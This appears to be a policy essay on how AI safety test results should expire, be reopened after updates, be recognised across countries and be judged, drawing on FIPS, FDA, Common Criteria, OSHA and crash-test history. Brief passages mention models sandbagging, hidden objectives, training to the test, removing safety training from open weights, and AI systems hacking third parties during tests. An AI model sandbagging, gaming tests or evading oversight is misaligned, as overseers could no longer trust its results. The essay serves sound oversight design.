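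The queue is now much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 24 November 2026 had 182 entries, down from 236 in September 2025. Twelve modules were waiting for a review to start, eight of them for less than four weeks. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had been waiting since 2025. Reviews still take months, and some modules had been under review since July or August.

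The encryption module for the Go programming language shows both the improvement and its limits. According to the timeline in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, the first version waited at least 200 days for a review. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) announced its certificate almost a year after it had appeared on NIST's list. The next version waited about 80 days for its review, but in mid-November, nearly seven months after joining the list, it was still going through reviewers' comments.

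NIST tried several remedies. In 2024 it offered interim certificates, which involved a less rigorous review and lasted two years instead of five. atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation* described the queue as much improved, but Lawlor wrote a year later that the interim certificates had not significantly shortened the process. The programme then planned narrower reviews for some modules, mainly simple software. It also makes a quick first check so that laboratories can correct a submission before it joins the queue (NIST, *Modules In Process*). *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates software for submitting and checking test evidence, but this was still a draft project in April. The timing suggests that the narrower reviews helped most. This is slightly worrying because reviewers who check less will probably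 miss more.

Expiry dates added to the pressure, because every remaining certificate under the older FIPS 140-2 standard became "historical" on the same day, 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies can keep historical modules in existing systems but should not choose them for new ones. In July, 285 modules were still under review for the newer standard and 234 were in laboratories. FedRAMP told cloud providers to choose between switching to an approved module, keeping the historical one and moving early to one awaiting approval, and added that it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here". An AI regime could avoid this rush by giving each result its own expiry date.

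### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application to the FDA. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new marketing application. The FDA reissued its guidance on these plans in August 2025, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

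A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The maker lists the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely impact. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one on a set of scans kept out of the training data. If it found fewer, the maker could not release it under the plan. Using the software to look for tumours would be a new purpose, so it would need a new application.

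The method saves time because the regulator judges the test before the maker has a result to defend. But the maker runs the test itself, so someone else should check a sample of the results. The method also works only for changes that people can describe in advance. A developer could plan a small round of training to stop a chatbot refusing harmless questions, but it could not honestly write such a plan for its next major model, because nobody knows yet what that model will be able to do.

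### What should reopen an AI result

Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important condition is no longer met. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, look again after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes quickly. The table applies this approach to four common changes.

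| Change | Why the old result may fail | What software can detect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training can add abilities or weaken refusals | A new digital fingerprint of the weights | Short test for small changes, full retest for large ones |
| Tools | A model that can run code can carry out an attack it could previously only describe | A longer list of tools or permissions | Retest the abilities the tool affects |
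| Safeguards | A new filter may miss requests the old one caught | New settings, or fewer blocked test requests | Retest the safeguards |
| Computing power at use | Longer attempts succeed more often | A higher limit on tokens per task | Retest at the new limit |

A model's fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file of its weights. Changing a single number in the file changes the code, so an auditor can confirm which version is running without seeing the weights. But the auditor can't tell from the code whether a change matters, and also needs a secure way to get the code from the developer's systems.

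An unchanged model can become more dangerous when outsiders write better software for running it as an agent, and monitoring the product would not detect this. Results therefore need expiry dates as well as conditions, but not all need the same one. If a tester has seen a particular version break into a network, that finding stays true of that version. A finding that the version couldn't break in depends on the methods testers knew at the time, so perhaps it should last only six months.

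### One model, three updates

Suppose a developer releases a model in January. An evaluator switches off its safeguards and has it attack a practice network 20 times, using up to 50 million tokens per run. The model never succeeds. In a separate test, the safeguards block 98 per cent of harmful requests. The report lists the weights' fingerprint, the tools, the token limit and the version of the safeguards. The attack result is valid for six months and the safeguard result for a year. The developer and evaluator also agree which kinds of retraining need only a short test.

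In March the developer retrains the model slightly so that it answers more medical questions. The fingerprint changes, but the agreed plan covers this. A two-day automated test gives the same scores as in January, so both results remain valid until their original expiry dates.

In June the developer keeps the same weights but lets the model run code on customers' servers and raises the limit to 500 million tokens. The cyber result lapses immediately, although the fingerprint is the same. The evaluator spends three weeks repeating the attacks, and the model now succeeds in 5 of 20 runs. The developer has to return to the old settings or restrict the new ones to customers it has vetted.

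In October the developer installs a faster safety filter. The June result still holds because the evaluator measured it with the safeguards switched off. Only the safeguard result lapses. In a week of tests, the new filter blocks only 91 per cent of harmful requests, so the developer goes back to the old one until it can fix the problem.

The three retests take about four and a half weeks in total, whereas three full six-week evaluations would take 18 weeks. With a queue as long as the one for FIPS in 2025, the developer would have had to wait until the following year for a result on even the March update.

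Small updates can add up. If each update is allowed to raise the share of harmful requests that get through by a tenth of its current value, seven updates could nearly double that share (1.1<sup>7</sup> is about 1.95). The short test should therefore compare each version with the last fully evaluated version, not with the one just before it.

### Learning from incidents

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Singer and colleagues argue that the state still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the reports. A short notice that something went wrong would not be enough for an evaluator to reproduce the failure.

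A useful report of a problem should reach whoever tested the model, and they should ask whether the test ought to have caught it. If so, the test may be flawed, and every other model that passed it needs to be re-examined. For instance, the Hugging Face attack cast doubt on reassuring results from agents tested one at a time, whichever company built them.

Developers will be slower to report incidents if every report suspends their right to sell. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI regulator could waive the fine when a developer reports an incident promptly, while still suspending any test result that the incident contradicted.

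### Whose certificates other countries accept

Under mutual recognition, countries accept one another's test results, so a company does not have to repeat the same test in each market. The Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, has the best-developed system of this kind for software. CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* lists 28 countries in the Common Criteria recognition arrangement, including the United States, Britain, Germany, India and Japan, but not China. Some members, such as Germany and Japan, issue certificates and accept those of other members, while others, such as Denmark and Finland, only accept them.

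The standard has seven levels of assurance, from a basic check that the product works as described to mathematical verification of its design. Members used to accept certificates up to level 4, but a new arrangement in September 2014 lowered that limit to level 2 in most cases, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. Members now accept certificates up to level 4 only if the product was tested against a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements and tests that specialists from several countries have agreed on for one type of product. They should treat any other certificate above level 2 as level 2, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*.

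Recognition stops at low levels because high ones depend more on judgement. At level 2, an evaluator mostly follows a set procedure, so a second laboratory should get the same result. Higher up, evaluators study the source code and invent their own attacks, so the flaws they find depend on their skill, which a foreign government can't easily judge. Governments also hesitate to trust another country's evaluators with products that protect their own secrets. European countries, which have worked together more closely, have recognised one another's certificates at higher levels, especially for smart cards.

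Recognition agreements also need updating when members change how they certify products. According to FMV, a Swedish defence agency with a certification body, government certifiers in EU member states could not issue new certificates under a new EU scheme after 27 February 2026, and private certifiers took over. The international arrangement had relied on governments to issue or supervise certificates, so its members had to agree on procedures for privately issued ones. AI would raise the same difficulty if Britain kept testing models in a government laboratory while American states relied on private auditors.

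Countries could start by accepting one another's results from automated AI tests with published settings, such as a fixed set of cyber tasks. Before accepting results that depend on an evaluator's skill, they would need a way to check that skill. Each country will probably keep running its own tests that use weapons secrets.

### What the AI institutes have tested together

Nine countries and the EU formed a network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024, with the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya among them. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

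The network's early joint tests examined testing methods more than the safety of particular models. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to see why their results differed. The second covered two models in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people still had to check the automatic graders' work. In a third exercise, in 2025, institutes tested AI agents for fraud, cyber ability and leaks of sensitive information. Microsoft describes related work outside the network, with institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, to extend a set of safety tests called AILuminate.

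These exercises are a necessary step towards recognition, because two countries can't accept each other's scores until they know why the scores differ. But the network issues no certificates, and no member has to accept another's findings. Two institutes can also test a model together, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3.

Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a broader political agreement, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Its main benefit could be including China, which belongs to the G20 but not to the network. Sharing incident reports would also help, because a fault that first appears in Brazil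 may affect users of the same model everywhere. However, G20 agreements are not normally binding, and the announced aims do not include accepting one another's test results. Even if the compact committed governments politically to having checks, someone would still have to make those checks comparable.

### Models that nobody can recall

Rules about updates and expiry assume that someone controls the product. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and change the model, and the developer can't withdraw or repair the copies. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A certificate that the original model refuses harmful requests would be almost no evidence that the altered copy does.

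Testers should measure what an open-weight model can do after someone has tried to make it dangerous. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and found that it still did worse than the company's closed o3 model. This is much more informative than testing whether the model refuses harmful requests, although it only covers the training methods and budget the researchers had. Because nobody can undo the release, the result should leave a wide safety margin in case better training methods appear later.

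The best Chinese open-weight models are not far behind the best publicly available closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed them by about three months on general benchmarks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, people could download a model with roughly GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability by mid-2027. The estimate is an average and could easily be wrong for a particular skill, but it gives banks and hospitals a rough deadline for repairing their systems.

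A government can make domestic developers test a model before they publish its weights, but it can't make foreign companies do so. It can still regulate domestic businesses that run the model for customers. For example, it could require a cloud provider to use a tested version, report changes to it and stop offering it when the test result expires. This would protect ordinary customers fairly well but do little about a criminal with a private copy. Early test results from closed models are the most useful against that danger, because defenders can use them to see what they may soon face.

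## Judging whether a regime reduces harm

Steamboat explosions became rarer after a new safety law passed in 1852, but better pumps and gauges arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the law helped. The same problem applies to most safety laws, because manufacturers keep improving their products for other reasons.

The timing of laws also misleads people. Legislatures tend to act after a terrible year, and a more ordinary year usually follows, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose an industry averages 10 fatal accidents a year, with some variation by chance. After a year with 16, the government passes a law that has no effect. The next year will probably have about 10 accidents, and the government can credit the law with a fall of more than a third.

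A law can also change how many accidents people report. Levine (2012), an economist, told Congress that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. The injury rates reported by very large factories then more than doubled, though the actual rates presumably had not. AI incident counts have the same problem. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each disclosed that their systems hacked third parties during tests. More capable agents could explain these disclosures, but so could companies becoming more willing to disclose.

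Voluntary schemes are especially hard to judge. OSHA has one for workplaces with good safety programmes, but only workplaces with below-average injury rates can join. Levine imagines 100 average firms adopting the scheme's methods, and supposes that the methods have no effect. Some firms would still have fewer injuries by luck, and only those could join, so the members would look safe and improved. A voluntary AI certificate would similarly attract developers that already expected to pass.

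### Inspections chosen by lottery

The best evidence comes from a regime that applies its rules or inspections to some firms at random. Researchers also need a measure of harm that the regime doesn't distort. California's workplace safety agency came close to providing both between 1996 and 2006, when it randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms, matching each pair by industry and region. All the firms had a single site. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because an inspection gives a firm no new reason to record more claims.

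Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent), and their injuries cost 26 per cent less (8.3 to 51.3 per cent), so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. The benefit lasted at least five years. The inspections did not detectably harm business, although the data could not rule out a fall in sales of as much as 8 per cent.

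The study is a little less random than its title suggests, because Levine and colleagues did not know which firms had been in the lottery and lost, so they chose comparison firms from all those without a recent inspection. The Department of Labor therefore rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate", while noting that the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand. A later study supports the result. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) examined a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random, and found 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over the next five years.

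Both studies measured the effect of adding inspections to existing rules. They don't show what the rules achieve by themselves, or how much the threat of inspection improves firms that are never inspected. Someone designing a new regime would want to know both.

### Crash tests for car buyers

Car safety ratings have a much longer record, and researchers have repeatedly compared them with deaths in real crashes. In 1972 Congress passed a law meant to give buyers information about how well cars protected people. The car safety regulator, NHTSA, began its rating tests in 1979 by driving cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour. The legal standard used 30, so the new test involved 36 per cent more energy. Belted dummies in the front seats recorded the forces on the head, chest and thighs.

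A car that did badly could stay on sale, but the agency published its results. According to a first-hand account from NRSPP, an Australian road safety programme, the agency compared American and Japanese cars at a press conference that spring, and Japanese officials brought statements about how they were improving theirs. *The New Car Assessment Program* (1995) explains that, starting with model year 1994, the agency replaced the technical figures with stars.

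*Highway Safety*, a 1995 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, questioned whether repeated tests gave consistent results and noted that the ratings applied only to frontal collisions.

That year the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, started a different test in which only 40 per cent of the car's width hit the barrier, so a smaller part of the structure had to absorb the crash. Most vehicles did poorly at first, but all now earn the top rating, "good", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*.

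European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups set up Euro NCAP, which published its first results on 4 February 1997. The Rover 100 did so badly that buyers stayed away and it soon went off sale, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*. Leading manufacturers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months later, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*.

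### Whether better-rated cars killed fewer people

Counting deaths by car model would be misleading, because fast cars attract reckless drivers. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided this problem by studying head-on collisions, where both cars are in essentially the same crash, however carefully each driver had been driving. Kahane, who worked for NHTSA, collected 396 such collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and at least one died. He then used the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes to calculate how many deaths to expect.

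In 125 of the collisions, one car had recorded more than 56 g on the dummy's chest in the NHTSA test and the other had not. Kahane expected 68.2 driver deaths in the cars with worse scores and 77.6 in the cars with better scores, and the actual numbers were 80 and 74. The relative risk is (74/77.6) ÷ (80/68.2), or 0.81, so drivers of the cars with better scores had a 19 per cent lower risk of death. Using all the dummy's measurements together, Kahane estimated the difference at 20 to 25 per cent. He chose some of his cut-off points after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate an effect, but other cut-offs also gave significant differences.

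Studies of the insurers' tests mostly find a lower risk of death in better-rated cars, though the size of the effect varies a lot. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) estimates that in head-on crashes the odds of death were 74 per cent lower in cars rated good than in cars rated poor (confidence interval 28 to 91 per cent). For side impacts, IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) reports a 70 per cent lower risk of driver death in vehicles rated good.

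The European evidence is more mixed. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, found that the ratings predicted severe and fatal injuries but not minor ones. The European Commission says cars with three or four stars are about 30 per cent safer than cars with two stars or no rating. But Segul-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton (2010), in *Real-world performance of vehicle crash test*, studied 1,259 British cases that resembled the test conditions and found no significant link between scores and deaths or serious injuries, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large benefit. In a Swedish sample of more than 200,000 two-car crashes, the risk of a fatal injury was 40 per cent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars.

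The ratings probably identify safer cars, but this does not prove that the rating programmes made cars safer, since manufacturers might have built the same cars anyway. Kahane found that drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 20 to 25 per cent between model years 1979 and 1991 while test scores improved, but he did not claim to know how much NHTSA's programme had contributed.

### Building for the test

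Some of the best evidence that testing changes designs comes from manufacturers improving only what the testers measured. In 2012 IIHS introduced a narrow-overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier on the driver's side, largely missing the car's main front structure. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and almost three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

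IIHS then crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. Only one performed well enough for a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). The Toyota RAV4 did worst, with its passenger compartment caving in up to 13 inches more on the passenger's side than on the driver's side.

The untested side works rather like a control group. The same engineers designed both sides for the same model year, so general progress can't easily explain why one was so much stronger. IIHS also ran its older test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and one other model, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left already tested that side in the older way, so manufacturers had a reason to strengthen it.

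Manufacturers reacted quickly when they expected a passenger-side rating. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) quotes an IIHS engineer who noticed improved passenger airbags that seemed designed for the coming test. Nearly every vehicle now earns a good rating on both sides, compared with about 10 per cent on the driver's side when the test began. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of good-rated vehicles had a 12 per cent lower risk of death in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones. The benefit is probably larger in narrow-overlap crashes, but federal databases can't identify those crashes, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

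Safety can fall behind in areas that a test ignores, as it did in back seats, which crash tests left out for decades. Front seats improved so much that the risk of death for belted passengers in newer cars became 46 per cent higher in the back than in the front. IIHS noticed this in real injury data and added a rear dummy in 2022. The Hyundai Sonata's rating rose from the lowest in 2023 to the highest for the 2025 model after Hyundai fitted better rear seat belts, according to Michigan Public's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* (2026). When every car passes a test, IIHS takes that as a sign that it needs a harder one.

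Critics of the US government's crash test think manufacturers now tune their cars mainly to earn high star ratings. The crash dummies' readings have barely improved in 20 years, and severe injuries mostly happen in crashes slower than the one in the test. So a test can be useful for its first decade and then lose most of its value.

AI developers can train a model for a known test far more easily than Toyota can rebuild a car. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, people tend to optimise the measure instead of its purpose. They want developers to promise not to train on test questions, and suggest that auditors plant recognisable data among the questions to detect cheating. Evaluators could also copy the passenger-side experiment by keeping a second, secret set of tests for the same ability. If a model behaves well on the public set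 but much worse on the secret one, it has probably been trained for the public tests.

### When the harm is rare

Researchers could study car ratings because thousands of people die in crashes every year, but an AI catastrophe might happen once or never. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing one, and a testing regime cuts this to 0.5 per cent. The chance of 30 years with no catastrophe is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent, without the regime and 0.995<sup>300</sup>, or about 22 per cent, with it. Even if the regime halved the danger, there would therefore probably be at least one catastrophe within 30 years.

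Trends in smaller harms will also be hard to interpret. Boilers were already becoming safer before the law changed, while AI models are becoming more capable of causing damage. Incidents could therefore rise under a good regime, though more slowly than they would have without it.

A regulator could test a regime by randomising within companies, since there are too few frontier developers to assign half of them to it by lottery. Of the many small updates developers make and the many internal jobs they give models, the regulator could choose a fifth at random for full outside review. It would monitor all of them in the same way and compare how often serious faults appeared in the reviewed and unreviewed groups over the next six months of use. This would measure how well the extra review prevents common faults, but not how well it prevents a catastrophe.

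### Four measures of an AI regime

Planting faulty models among normal ones, as suggested for accrediting auditors, could also show how well the whole regime works. The detection rate is the share of planted faulty models that testers catch, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal models that they wrongly flag. If testers catch 16 of 20 faulty models, the detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 56 to 94 per cent. Suppose one real model in ten has a similar fault and the false alarm rate is 10 per cent. A model that passes then has a 2.4 per cent chance of being faulty (0.02/0.83), compared with 10 per cent before the test.

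The detection rate depends heavily on the kind of fault. In 2025, most teams in an Anthropic exercise found the model's hidden objective, but testers in a UK AISI exercise could not reliably identify models that researchers had trained to sandbag (deliberately underperform). Organisers should therefore publish a separate rate for each kind of fault.

**Agreement between independent testers.** Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat some audits with equal access. The percentage of matching verdicts can exaggerate agreement, because some verdicts would match by chance. Suppose two teams each check the same 100 safety claims, each approves 90, and they give the same verdict on 90. If they had approved claims at random at that rate, their verdicts would still have matched on about 82. A common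 correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This is only moderate agreement, and of the 15 claims that at least one team rejected, both teams rejected only 5.

Comparing two teams' findings can also help to estimate how many faults both missed. If one finds 12 serious faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6, or 20. Together they found 16, so both missed about four. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults. Two teams can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, as when METR accepted Anthropic's rating of its risk but not the main grounds for that rating.

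One measure of whether a regime reduces harm is the share of evaluations after which the developer delayed the release, restricted it or added safeguards because of a result. Before testing starts, the developer would give the regulator its planned release date, safeguards and customers, so that later changes can be identified. The reason for each change has to be on record. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how two leading American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government, but that would count only if a test result had prompted it. A low share is not always bad, since developers may fix problems beforehand when they expect a strict test.

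**Incidents in systems that passed.** If testers catch 18 serious faults before release and six more cause incidents afterwards, the tests missed at least a quarter (6/24). A regulator should also compare incidents per million hours of use between systems with good and mediocre test results, much as Kahane compared cars. Developers would have to report hours of use, and the definition of an incident would have to stay the same from year to year.

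Nobody appears to publish any of these measures regularly for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public reports on audit quality, published at least quarterly.

| Measure | What exists in December 2026 | Sign that testing has become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | Occasional research exercises | Testers miss most faults, or organisers stop planting them |
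| Agreement between testers | Some joint tests by government institutes | Auditors always agree because they use the same checklist |
| Release decisions changed | Scattered examples in reports | Testers report serious faults, but releases go ahead as planned |
| Incidents in systems that passed | Incident reports to California, with no public link to test results | Systems with good results cause as many incidents as the rest |

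California must publish an anonymized summary of its incident reports each year from 2027. The anonymity protects companies, but it will keep outsiders from matching an incident to the evaluation that missed it. The state could match them itself and publish only the totals.

Testing may have become a formality if results cluster just inside the limit, as they did among Gujarat's pollution auditors, or if the pass rate stays near 100 per cent for years while customers and journalists, rather than testers, find the serious faults. A high pass rate alone doesn't show this, since nearly every car passes the insurers' older tests and cars did become safer.

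A regulator should decide in advance how it will respond to signs that its tests or auditors are missing problems. For example, it could promise to replace any test that every model has passed for a year, and to suspend auditors who miss more than half of the planted faults twice in a row. If it waits until those signs appear, auditors and developers who are comfortable with the existing tests will have a strong incentive to dispute them.
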